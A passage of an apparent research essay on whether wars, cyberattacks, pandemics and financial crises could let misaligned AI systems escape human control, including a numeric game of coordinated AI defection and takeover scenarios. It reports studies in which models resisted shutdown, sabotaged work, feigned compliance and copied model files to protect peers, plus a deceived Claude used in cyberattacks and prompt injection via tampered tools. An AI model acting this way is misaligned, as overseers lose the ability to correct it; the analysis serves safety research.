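These cases offer less support for the idea that a cyberattack would give AI systems enough time to secure control. Maersk's staff booked cargo by hand and over WhatsApp, and the company later said that its volumes had fallen by only about 20 percent. In the shock model, resistance needed a three-month shortfall to succeed, but most victims restored essential services within two weeks. Some took longer, and FedEx's subsidiary TNT Express was still restoring systems in September 2017. However, no intelligent opponent was trying to undo the repairs. A defecting AI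 system with access to the backups could make recovery take much longer.

### Stopping an AI system over a broken network

A cyberattack can disable the equipment that people would use to stop an AI system. In the invented electricity company described earlier, an engineer who wanted to stop the maintenance agent would log in, cancel the agent's account, isolate the computers it had changed and restore clean copies. A failure like CrowdStrike's could crash the engineer's computer. An attack like NotPetya could destroy the account records, so nobody could log in to cancel the agent's account.

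A large cyberattack would usually hamper the agent as well as its overseers. An agent running on the crashed machines would stop, and one that reached the substations through the ruined network would lose contact with them. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage stopped most software on the machines they hit, so AI agents installed there would probably have stopped too. These cases suggest that a large cyberattack doesn't automatically favour AI.

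The danger arises when the agent depends on different equipment from the people supervising it. For example, the agent might run in an outside data centre with its own link to the company. Many systems issue digital passes that stay valid for a fixed period without being checked against the server that issued them, so the agent could keep working for hours after that server failed. Engineers would then have to cut the link by hand, which is easy if somebody on site knows which one it is. A company can find out in peacetime whether it has this problem by switching off its login servers for an hour and seeing what still runs.

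### More attacks, and more access for defenders

Criminals and spies have used AI agents more in their attacks since September 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

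Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least about eight times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't separate those from the rest or measure the harm done. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

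These attacks probably reduce human response capacity mainly by flooding security staff with ordinary break-ins, which leaves them less time to watch their own AI systems. The attacks don't resemble a collapse, and they barely affect the power and processors that AI needs, because the attackers need them too. A long campaign of this sort could therefore reduce the safety margin more than a spectacular attack like NotPetya, which takes AI systems down along with everything else.

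It also gives defenders a reason to hand more authority to AI. CrowdStrike calculated that in 2024 criminals took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another, and 51 seconds in the fastest case. An analyst who has to read an alert, call a colleague and get permission to disconnect a server may be too late. An AI agent can disconnect it in seconds, but only if it already has permission to do so, and it may also need permission to change software on any machine.

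Those are roughly the permissions that would help a defecting system. The CrowdStrike outage was accidental, and it was so severe partly because the company's software ran at the deepest level of Windows, where security products must run to catch skilled intruders. AI security agents would have similar access and some ability to plan, and AISI's tests have shown how well the newest models can attack a hardened network when told to.

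Refusing to use AI for defence could easily be the worse choice, because attackers will use it anyway. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected technology companies and other organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. Such work increases people's capacity to respond and doesn't require lasting control over anyone's network. The British assessment also gives a reason not to panic. If ordinary precautions stop nearly all of these attacks, most organisations can first update their software and make their logins more secure, and give an AI agent emergency powers only where speed is the problem.

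### When AI agents carry out the attack

A crisis is harder to call exogenous when AI carries out most of it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm. This was still a human attack, because people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

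The attack would still be exogenous for a hospital that used Claude, as long as the hospital's own copies did not help carry it out. But the hospital would have learned that a false story can get the model it relies on to act against organisations like itself.

Attackers can also use the victim's own AI. In August 2025, somebody tampered with Nx, a popular set of programming tools, and added code that told AI coding assistants installed on victims' computers to search for passwords and other secrets. Those assistants helped cause the breach, so it was not exogenous to them, but they weren't defecting, since they were following instructions they treated as legitimate. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a more extreme version, in which weak oversight of powerful AI leads to loss of control and the AI systems themselves become the threat.

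The danger a crisis poses depends partly on who chooses its timing. If people do, AI systems that would resist human control have to wait for an opportunity that may never come, and a government can reduce the danger by making crises rarer or less damaging. If AI systems can start a crisis themselves, or escalate a small human attack into a large one, they can choose a moment that favours them. This second possibility is not purely hypothetical. In AISI's cyber test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its intended scope and affected real organisations, though nothing suggests that it was trying to weaken anyone's control over AI.

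In the first hours of an attack, defenders may be unable to tell whether an agent copying files at night is directed by a criminal, misled by a planted instruction, or acting on its own goals. The safe response to all three is to suspend the agent's access, but that is a hard order to give if the agent is also their best defence against the attack.

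## Assessing pandemics and financial collapses

In a pandemic, supervisors, engineers and officials fall ill or stay at home, while the AI systems they watch keep their electricity, passwords and abilities. Wars and large cyberattacks, by contrast, damage some of the machines AI runs on. A pandemic is therefore the clearest case for the idea that a crisis reduces people's capacity to respond more than it reduces the latent power of AI. A financial collapse is a less obvious case, because people are healthy and the servers work, but governments and companies have less money to pay staff and run servers.

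### Staffing during COVID-19

COVID-19 is the best recent test, although nobody then relied on AI agents to run essential services. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, gives an official death toll of more than 7 million and estimates of excess deaths ranging from 19.2 million to 36.3 million.

Hospital staff were among the most exposed. Sickness absence in the English health service rose from 4.0 percent in April 2019 to 6.2 percent in April 2020, and reached 6.7 percent in January 2022, when the Omicron variant was spreading. These figures probably understate the shortage, because healthy staff also had to isolate. That January, the armed forces sent about 200 people to help London's hospitals, and the government asked public services to test their plans against losing up to a quarter of their staff. Even so, most health workers were at work in the worst months.

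An average absence rate can hide a much bigger problem in a small team, and often only a small team understands a particular AI system well. Suppose it takes three of a company's four specialist engineers to shut one down safely. If each has a 7 percent chance of being absent on a given day, the company will be short of engineers on about 3 days in 100, rising to about 26 if the chance is 25 percent. This assumes that the engineers fall ill independently, which is optimistic if they share an office.

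Electricity companies recognised this problem early. Few people can run a grid control room, and training a replacement takes a long time. In March 2020, New York's grid operator moved more than thirty volunteers into temporary housing at its control centres, where they lived apart from their families for weeks and kept the grid running. But a company can protect staff this way only if it already knows who is irreplaceable, and many companies may not know which of the people supervising their AI are.

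The US tax agency closed its processing centres in the spring of 2020, and by mid-May about 4.7 million paper tax returns were waiting to be processed. Yet by early June its computers had sent out about 159 million relief payments worth $267 billion. Congress's audit office found that nearly 1.1 million payments had gone to dead people because the agency, under orders to pay as fast as possible, had not checked the first batches against death records. The software did what its operators had asked, but the same missing check would have made it easier for a system acting against their wishes to divert money.

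### Automation and powers that outlasted the emergency

The closest thing to emergency delegation to AI happened at YouTube. The company normally had human reviewers check many of the videos its software flagged. When it sent reviewers home in March 2020, it let the software remove more videos without human review. Removals rose from about 6 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second. Successful appeals rose from about 41,000 to more than 160,000, and the share of appeals that succeeded doubled to about half. By September YouTube was bringing reviewers back.

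With fewer people checking its work, the software made many more mistakes. The company could easily count these errors because angry users reported them, and it took back the extra permission within about six months. But an AI system that approves maintenance work at a power station might produce no complaints until something breaks.

Evidence that the pandemic permanently sped up automation is weaker. Factories worldwide installed about 517,000 industrial robots in 2021, a record at the time and 31 percent more than in 2020. Some of that increase probably came from delayed orders and strong demand for goods, and North American robot orders fell by about 30 percent in 2023.

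Some emergency powers outlasted their original justification. Hungary's government had been ruling partly by decree because of the pandemic. In May 2022, days before that authority expired, it declared a new state of emergency over the war in Ukraine. Parliament then repeatedly extended the new state of emergency. In Singapore, ministers had promised that data from a contact-tracing system would be used only for contact tracing, but in January 2021 the government admitted that the police could use it in criminal investigations. Parliament then limited that use to serious crimes.

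Other governments gave their emergency powers back. In Britain, most of the temporary measures in the Coronavirus Act expired after two years. These cases suggest that emergency access sometimes becomes permanent, and Hungary's example shows that a government can use a second crisis as a new excuse for emergency powers. They do not show how often access given to AI systems would become permanent. People might find that access harder to withdraw once they depended on it.

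### AI also needs people who can come to work

Influenza disrupted technology more directly in October 1918, when it kept about a quarter of Philadelphia's telephone operators off work and the telephone company asked the public to make only essential calls. Operators connected calls by hand, so service got worse when they were absent. Because of automation, a modern service can run normally for weeks with hardly anyone watching it.

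A data centre cannot run forever without people, because someone has to repair the cooling, deliver diesel and run the power stations. In 2020 those people mostly kept working. The US government put data-centre operators on its list of essential workers, and the data centres handled a large increase in demand. Zoom, the video-call service, went from 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020. New hardware was harder to get. A US government survey found that the typical chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. The shortage slowed the growth of computing, but companies could keep running the machines they already had.

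But the same evidence also counts against the claim, because a disease mild enough to let technicians go to work also lets most supervisors work. In April 2020 nearly half of British workers did some of their work from home, and engineers can supervise software remotely. A much deadlier disease might keep supervisors away, but it would also keep away power workers and tanker drivers, and AI would soon lose the electricity and fuel it depends on.

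The danger is therefore greatest when enough people come to work to keep the servers running but not enough to supervise the AI systems on them. A government could create this situation by accident if it gave vaccines, masks and travel permits to data-centre technicians but not to the people who check AI systems' decisions. Working from home creates a related weakness, because engineers can see the AI system only through a network connection and cannot physically unplug it.

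Distrust also made it harder to respond. Chatham House found that misinformation and low public trust led people to resist emergency measures, while governments blamed one another instead of cooperating. A government that ordered hospitals to shut down a suspect AI system might meet the same resistance, particularly if the system seemed to be saving lives.

COVID-19 suggests that a pandemic could make it easier for AI to resist human control, but it gives weaker evidence that the effect would be large. People could do less while software kept working, sometimes with wider permissions, but the measured staff losses were moderate and most services coped. However, the pandemic lasted for years and came in waves, unlike the cyberattacks of recent years. If AI needed three months to resist successfully, as in the earlier shock model, a pandemic could last long enough.

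### How similar traders deepen a fall

Financial collapses often get worse because many investors have to sell at once. Suppose a fund holds shares worth 100, financed with 80 of borrowed money and 20 of its own, and its rules limit its holdings to five times its own money. If share prices fall by 4 percent, the shares are worth 96 and the fund's own money shrinks to 16. It may now hold only 80, so a loss of 4 forces it to sell shares worth 16.

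If other investors judge the shares differently, they buy them and the fall stops, but if most funds use similar risk software, they all sell together. If this pushes prices down another 3 percent, the fund's own money drops to 13.6, its limit drops to 68, and it has to sell another 9.6. Every fund is following a sensible rule, and none intends a crash.

This mechanism does not require AI. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* suggests that hedge funds helped push up French government borrowing costs that year by reducing their own borrowing, although little of the stress spread to other markets. AI adds to the risk if it makes investors act more alike or sell faster than anyone can respond.

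### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by US regulators, reconstructs the best-known example of automated trading going wrong. An investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the first contracts and soon began trading them rapidly among themselves, which raised the trading volume and made the selling program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

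The contract lost more than 5 percent in under five minutes. A safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover when trading restarted. But by then many firms' systems had paused automatically because prices looked wrong. With the usual buyers gone, some shares in large companies sold for one cent. Most prices returned to reasonable levels about 20 minutes later. US prosecutors later blamed part of the crash on Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel.

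Regulators responded with *circuit breakers* for individual shares, which at first paused trading for five minutes after a 10 percent move. They also tightened the breaker for the whole US market, which had not gone off in 2010. It now stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, which happened four times in March 2020 as COVID-19 spread. But on 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 separate pauses made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

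The five-second pause is encouraging for anyone who wants to control fast software. It worked because the exchange enforced it from outside the trading programs and applied it to everyone at once. When individual firms switched off their own systems, they removed buyers and made share prices fall further. But a stock market, unlike a hospital or a power grid, can close for 15 minutes without much harm.

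People can also fail to stop their own software when nothing else is wrong. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent out millions of unwanted orders and cost the company about $440 million in 45 minutes. Its engineers were healthy, at work and very motivated, but they didn't know which part had failed. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the losses grow faster.

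### AI and financial stability

Official bodies have mainly worried that AI systems will make the same mistakes at the same time. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that investors who rely on a few shared models or data sets could take similar positions and then sell together under stress. It cited International Monetary Fund work in which people consulted about generative AI in markets named herding and market concentration as the top risk.

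In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated a fund whose investors were AI programs that each decided whether to withdraw their money. Some investors used Q-learning, a simple kind of trial-and-error learning, and all of them withdrew even when the fund was sound. During training they had sometimes stayed in and lost everything, while leaving always paid a little, so they learned to leave.

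In a simplified game, investors based on large language models never withdrew from a sound fund. When the fund's health was middling, they disagreed about what the others would do, even though they were identical and had the same instructions. Giving each one its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund made them act more alike. So copies of one model don't automatically behave identically, and small changes in their information can make their behavior more similar. A real investor would have more choices than staying or leaving.

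Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, model AI traders that interpret market information in similar ways, and find that this similarity can make the market unstable. Evidence from real institutions is limited. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) compares the returns of institutions that disclose using AI. Its theory implies that these institutions make similar errors in both calm and turbulent periods, so the differences between their returns should not grow under stress. The variance of those differences was 1.08 times as large in turbulent quarters as in calm ones, statistically indistinguishable from no change. This fits the theory, but failing to find a difference is only weak support for it. Quarterly returns also can't reveal a crash that lasts 20 minutes.

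How much authority AI has in finance depends on what counts as AI. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that machine-learning algorithms account for 60 to 70 percent of share trading in the United States and other major markets. Most of these are presumably narrow programs that can trade very fast but couldn't plan an escape from human control. More capable agents have less freedom. In a survey of British financial firms covered in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 46 percent used agents that could act within set limits, but only 2 percent used agents with broad autonomy. The Bank of England's financial policy committee considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited.

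Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden nevertheless urged central banks to adapt quickly in *Agents of change* (2026). According to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, she thinks it is unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does, and has raised the possibility of "kill switches" for firms' AI. In the slides *AI and financial stability* (2025), which draw on his work with Andreas Uthemann, Danielsson argues that AI systems can't simply be turned off, because the financial system depends on them and a shutdown might cause more disruption. The flash crash supports this. His further claim that AI might anticipate and adapt to attempts to shut it down is more speculative.

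Most of this research concerns accidents, but in 2025 the Bank raised the more worrying possibility that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Such a model would be misaligned in a fairly ordinary way, pursuing profit as instructed but by means its owners never wanted. It would not need to be trying to escape human control, but the stress it caused could give another system an opportunity to do so.

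AI could also set off a financial crisis through hacking. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, warned in the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) that the newest models could change the speed and scale of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence across markets. The Financial Stability Board (2026) also highlighted heavy borrowing by investors, which could combine with high share prices and optimism about AI to deepen a market fall.

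### Oversight and AI spending in a slump

A crash lasts minutes or days, but the slump after it can reduce people's ability to respond for years. *Crisis Risk and Risk Management* (Stulz, 2023) reports that rich countries entered a recession in about 11 percent of years from 1870 to 2008. In another sample, about a quarter of peacetime recessions involved a financial crisis. A country has about a 2.3 percent chance each year of entering a slump in which output falls by at least 10 percent. These slumps most often last two years, though some last more than ten.

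Organisations short of money tend to cut work whose benefits are hard to see, which includes successful oversight. US state and local health departments lost at least 38,000 jobs after the 2008 recession, according to a 2020 investigation by the Associated Press and Kaiser Health News, and many departments had not recovered when COVID-19 arrived. A few technology companies have cut AI oversight while saving money. For example, Microsoft dissolved an AI ethics team during its layoffs in early 2023, although it kept its central office for responsible AI. Nobody has measured whether such cuts are typical.

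A slump also gives companies a reason to replace people with machines. *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), by Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn, found from US job advertisements that employers in the areas hit hardest by the 2008 recession raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere, and that their requirements were still higher in 2015. These increases were accompanied by more investment in computers. A company that replaces clerks with AI in the next slump will probably also be tempted to drop some of the people who check the AI's work. If it does, it will have lost both supervisors and workers who could do the job by hand.

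The opposite effect could be just as large, because AI companies now depend heavily on borrowed money. Large technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total, according to a Bank of England estimate in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). If investors lost confidence, firms would cancel data centres and train fewer large models. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) tested a scenario in which disappointment about AI profits cuts US share prices by 45 percent over six quarters. In that scenario, British output falls by 2.2 percentage points, and earlier stress tests suggest the banks would survive.

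A crash in AI shares would probably slow the growth of latent AI power, but not reverse it. After the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, bankrupt companies' cables stayed in the ground and new owners bought them cheaply. Data centres could also be sold and keep running, though their chips would age faster than cables. Cheap computing might lead more struggling firms to use AI. In the shock model, the safety margin would shrink more slowly because AI improved more slowly, but people would also have less money to rebuild it. Whether the margin ended up larger would depend on whether spending fell further on AI development or on rebuilding the margin.

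Governments can respond quickly to financial panics. In 2008, central banks and finance ministries already had the institutions and emergency powers they needed, which Chatham House considers one reason the response succeeded. Officials were also at work and could reach one another by phone. But the Bank of England warned in November that rising public debt was reducing governments' capacity to respond to shocks.

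### The four crisis types compared

The table marks each entry as data or reasoning, except in the last column, where the entries are judgements. "Data" means that people observed the effect in at least one real crisis, though it may not recur.

| Crisis | Speed | Duration | Effect on people | Effect on AI | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | Hours (data) | Weeks to years (data) | Hurried checks (data); scattered or cut-off staff in a country under attack (reasoning) | Damage to some data centres, heavier reliance on AI elsewhere (data) | Fair for a distant war, weak for a country under attack |
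| Large cyberattack | Minutes to a day (data) | Usually days or weeks (data); longer against an AI that undoes repairs (reasoning) | Staff lose their tools and logins (data) | Software on the same machines stops (data); agents elsewhere may keep running (reasoning) | Good on repair times, weak on AI agents |
| Pandemic | Weeks (data) | Months to years, in waves (data) | Moderate staff absence (data); severe absence with a deadlier disease (reasoning) | Software keeps running, sometimes with wider permissions; new chips become scarce (data) | Good on staffing, weak on AI supervision |
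| Financial collapse | Minutes for a crash (data), months for a slump (data) | Often about two years for the deepest slumps (data) | Staff stay healthy, but some oversight jobs go (data); AI supervisors lose theirs too (reasoning) | Less new construction, existing systems keep running (reasoning) | Good on markets, weak on AI oversight |

A pandemic fits the claim best because it lasts a long time and does little damage to AI. But it also starts slowly, so people would have weeks to decide which supervisors to protect and which permissions to freeze, whereas they might have only hours in a war or cyberattack.

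These crises can also overlap. COVID-19 triggered the stock market's circuit breakers within weeks, and Stulz finds that political crises make economic ones more likely, though he finds no evidence that economic and financial crises are becoming more frequent. A slump that reduces the number of supervisors might do little harm by itself, but if a pandemic followed, each absence would matter more because there would be fewer supervisors to begin with.

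## Judging whether many AI systems would act or fail at once

The third premise of the crisis claim is that many AI systems would act or fail together, so people could not deal with them one at a time.

Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) distinguishes four ways AI agents could have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to disempower all of humanity if they tried. The table adds examples from the hypothetical country under attack.

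| Kind | What would lead to takeover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries, without help from other agents | The defence-planning system seizes control alone |
| Coordinated | Several agents work together, and are able to do so | The freight and defence systems agree on a date in messages that nobody reads |
| Short-term correlated | Several agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Three systems defect in the same week of the war, each for its own ends |
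| Long-term correlated | Several agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating | A system defects every few months, and people never fully recover in between |

Carlsmith wants the rest of the world to stay strong enough to stop any single AI system from taking over. But he points out that stopping a very capable AI hacker may require a very capable AI defender. The AI systems that keep each other in check could then overpower people if they joined forces. Preventing them from communicating privately would help against a joint plan, but not against systems that act separately in the same week. If the attempts are months apart, people have more time to deal with each one before the next.

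A crisis can cause AI incidents to pile up by slowing repairs. Suppose a country's AI systems cause five serious incidents a year, at random and for unrelated reasons, and each takes two weeks to fix. The chance that three or more are unresolved at any moment is about 0.1 percent. If a long pandemic stretches the repair time to three months, the chance rises to about 13 percent, even though incidents are no more frequent than before.

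### A cue that many systems can see

Carlsmith thinks it highly unlikely that agents that never coordinate would all seek power at exactly the same moment. But a war or a natural disaster could change many agents' incentives at once, because an attempt that would have failed before the crisis might now succeed. Blackouts can lead strangers to loot the same streets for much the same reason. The agents would need a way to learn about the crisis, but they wouldn't need a shared goal or a secret channel.

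One system's attempt could also prompt others. It might cause enough disorder to make further attempts worthwhile, or other systems might want a share of what the first one gains. Carlsmith adds that if people catch the first system, the others may be in a worse position afterwards, so waiting becomes riskier. The crisis then only has to prompt the boldest system to act, much as one person's protest can lead others to show opposition they had hidden. However, a first attempt also alerts people, who can suspend the other systems if they act quickly enough.

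Similar systems could also malfunction together by accident, because a crisis produces inputs unlike those in their training. Stix and colleagues describe a harmless example from the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked what a certain obscure username referred to, they got an explanation of the word "distribute". Both models used the same vocabulary of text fragments, so they had the same weakness.

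Investigators might be able to tell afterwards whether the systems had malfunctioned or deliberately defected. A malfunction would affect systems with nothing to gain from defecting, such as one that answers questions for a library, as well as military systems. If only systems with a real chance of success misbehaved, deliberate defection would be the better explanation.

### Shock or malfunction as the trigger

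Stix and colleagues compare living in a state of vulnerability to sitting on a powder keg. In their account the spark is always a malfunction, either misalignment or a "pure malfunction", such as a software error in a system whose goals are fine. In Christiano's cascade, the spark is an outside shock.

They disagree less than this suggests. A war doesn't make a well-aligned, working AI system defect, so Stix and colleagues are right that a shock isn't enough. But a system might have been misaligned for years before the war without doing visible harm, in which case its misalignment doesn't explain the timing of the disaster. Stix and colleagues allow for this with "suspended" loss of control, in which a system may be gathering resources, or safeguards may still be containing it. People might not know they are in this condition, or why nothing has happened yet. A shock could end the suspension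 by removing the safeguards. It could also directly cause a pure malfunction by feeding a system strange inputs.

A government that worries mainly about malfunctions will fund alignment research and testing, while one that worries mainly about shocks will fund spare staff and manual alternatives. Stix and colleagues argue that pure malfunctions would remain even if researchers solved alignment, because it is extremely hard to show in advance that a system will never malfunction. This is a good reason not to fund alignment alone.

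### A coordination game with numbers

Even if a crisis makes resistance possible, each AI system may hold back because it doubts that enough others will join. Economists model this problem with *global games*, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993. In these games, each player sees a slightly inaccurate signal of the chance of success and benefits from acting only if enough others also act. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) applies them to coups and separates whether an overthrow is feasible from whether the plotters would want it.

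In an invented example, many misaligned AI systems each decide whether to defect. Resistance succeeds if a large enough share of them defects, and the share needed rises with people's capacity to respond. A system gains 1 point by joining a successful attempt and loses 3 by joining a failed one, because people catch and replace it. Cooperating earns 0, so defecting is better on average only if the chance of success is above 75 percent. Attackers in *Informational Puts* (2024) face a similar choice. They gain if the regime fails while they attack, but attacking reduces their payoff whether or not it fails.

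Each system's estimate of the minimum share needed for resistance to succeed is within 5 percentage points of the true figure, and it has no other information about that share. A system defects if its estimate is below a certain cutoff. One whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff can't tell how its estimate ranks among the others, so it treats every share of defectors from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. If success takes 25 percent, it has a 75 percent chance of success, which is just enough to make defecting worthwhile. So resistance succeeds when it needs less than 25 percent of the systems and fails when it needs more.

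Around that point, a small change in the share of systems that resistance needs reverses the outcome. Each system defects if it estimates that share to be below 22.5 percent. If resistance actually needs 26 percent, 15 percent of the systems defect and they lose, but if it needs 24 percent, 35 percent defect and they win.

Now suppose a war lowers the minimum share of systems needed for success from 60 percent to 40. The systems could easily win if they all defected, but none does, because none can count on the others. If the war also leaves supervisors so overworked that they catch fewer of the systems that fail, the average loss from failure might drop from 3 points to 1. A system would then need only a 50 percent chance of success to defect. Resistance would work whenever it needed less than 50 percent of the systems, so the war would set off a successful revolt.

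The game leaves out two things that could make defection easier. A war is public, and if every system knew the exact minimum, and knew that the others knew it too, they might all defect because each expected the rest to. They might also all cooperate, and no one could predict which from the numbers alone. The game also treats every system as a separate player, but copies of one model might expect each other to reach the same decision, so a model that runs 45 percent of the systems could behave almost like a single player. Copies don't always agree, though. Anand and colleagues found that identical AI investors disagreed about what the others would do.

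### Mistakes that different models share

Concern about shared mistakes predates today's AI agents. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that decision-makers who adopt the same scoring rule can each choose sensibly and still produce a worse result overall, because they all fail on the same cases.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether using different models prevents shared errors. For multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent at random.

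Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people taking a test would also agree more often than chance. More worryingly, the most accurate models made the most similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A government that buys the best model from each of three companies may get less variety than it expects.

The same researchers simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none.

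*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar designs as causes. But these figures probably exaggerate the problem, because even forecasters who have never met can make identical errors. For example, both will give a coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads, and they will then be wrong by the same amount in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how independent models would behave, and on which models and questions researchers include.

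These experiments tested ordinary mistakes, so they are better evidence about malfunctions than about defection. They also give reason to doubt AI monitors. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others overrates the less accurate ones, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. A monitor could miss a fault in another system for the same reason. Dung and Mai (2025) raise a similar problem with layering alignment techniques, which helps only to the extent that the techniques fail in different circumstances. Three safeguards that each miss one in ten failures would together miss one in a thousand if their misses were independent, but one in ten if they all missed the same cases.

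### Cooperation and collusion between AI agents

Some AI models protect each other without being told to. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested eight models from six developers in situations where another model faced shutdown. The researchers told each model only that the other existed and how it had behaved. All eight sometimes protected the other model by putting errors in their own work, disabling shutdown mechanisms, pretending to comply, or trying to copy model files to another server. The rates reached 99 percent in some cases, and the models did more to protect peers that had been cooperative.

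An AI monitor that behaved like this in a crisis could hide another system's defection without any agreement between them. But protecting a peer is very different from planning a takeover with it. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the cause might be imitation of human protectiveness, a general aversion to harming other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". If a model would also protect a human colleague from being fired, it isn't siding with AI against people.

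Models also respond differently to shutdown. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports that GPT-4o tried to preserve itself in 1 percent of trials when alone and 43 percent when the test included a peer. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figure rose from 2 to 83 percent. But across the four models tested, some overrode the shutdown, some refused on principle and some complied fully. In a real emergency, people could still work with the systems that complied.

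Private communication doesn't reliably help AI agents cooperate, either. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), four models played strategic games in which they could signal to each other with numbers. They settled on a small set of signals, often taken from the game's pay-offs, which human overseers would find harder to interpret than ordinary language. Yet signalling tended to reduce cooperation in pairings that involved "selfish" agents, and its effect varied from model to model. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) added agents that promised to cooperate and then didn't. Some models usually stopped cooperating once they detected the betrayal, while others kept trying and were exploited, so a plot among such different models would be fragile.

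AI agents may struggle to act together even when their survival depends on it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) put five agents in charge of a shared fishery, where they could discuss rules, write them as short programs and vote on them. In the harshest version, fishing alone couldn't support all five. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted those rules down. They did sometimes sacrifice others or themselves, and the researchers could make them more or less willing to do so.

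### Language models in simulated crises

The closest experimental parallel to Carlsmith's shared cue comes from war games. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) had language models play rival states over ten periods. War broke out in 65 percent of the basic games, and in 42.5 percent when the agents could send public messages. When the agents knew in advance that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. They reasoned that nobody would have any incentive to hold back in the last period, so there was little point in holding back in the one before, and so on back to the first.

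Some models were initially much more warlike than others, but the same information pushed them in the same direction. A crisis that made human control look temporary might similarly weaken AI systems' reasons to cooperate with people. However, this information made the agents attack *each other*, so AI systems that defected in the same week might also fight among themselves. That would be very dangerous for people but would make a stable AI coalition less likely.

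*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cast GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. None of them gave in or withdrew, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply, and full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but happened. If armed forces on both sides relied on advice from models like these, a shared reluctance to back down could make a war worse even if no system turned against its operators.

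Older war games are now mainly of historical interest. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared national security experts with language models in a fictional US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests newer models on escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

### Rival goals and loyal systems

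In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, Richard Ngo objected that the AI systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have a reason to police each other. He compared a mass AI defection to every world leader launching a coup at once. The world might not recover from that, but this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai replied that something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders took power for themselves without especially strong coordination. He thought most of today's leaders can't see how a coup would get them anything better than the power they already have. AI systems might see more to gain if they expected people to take their influence away later.

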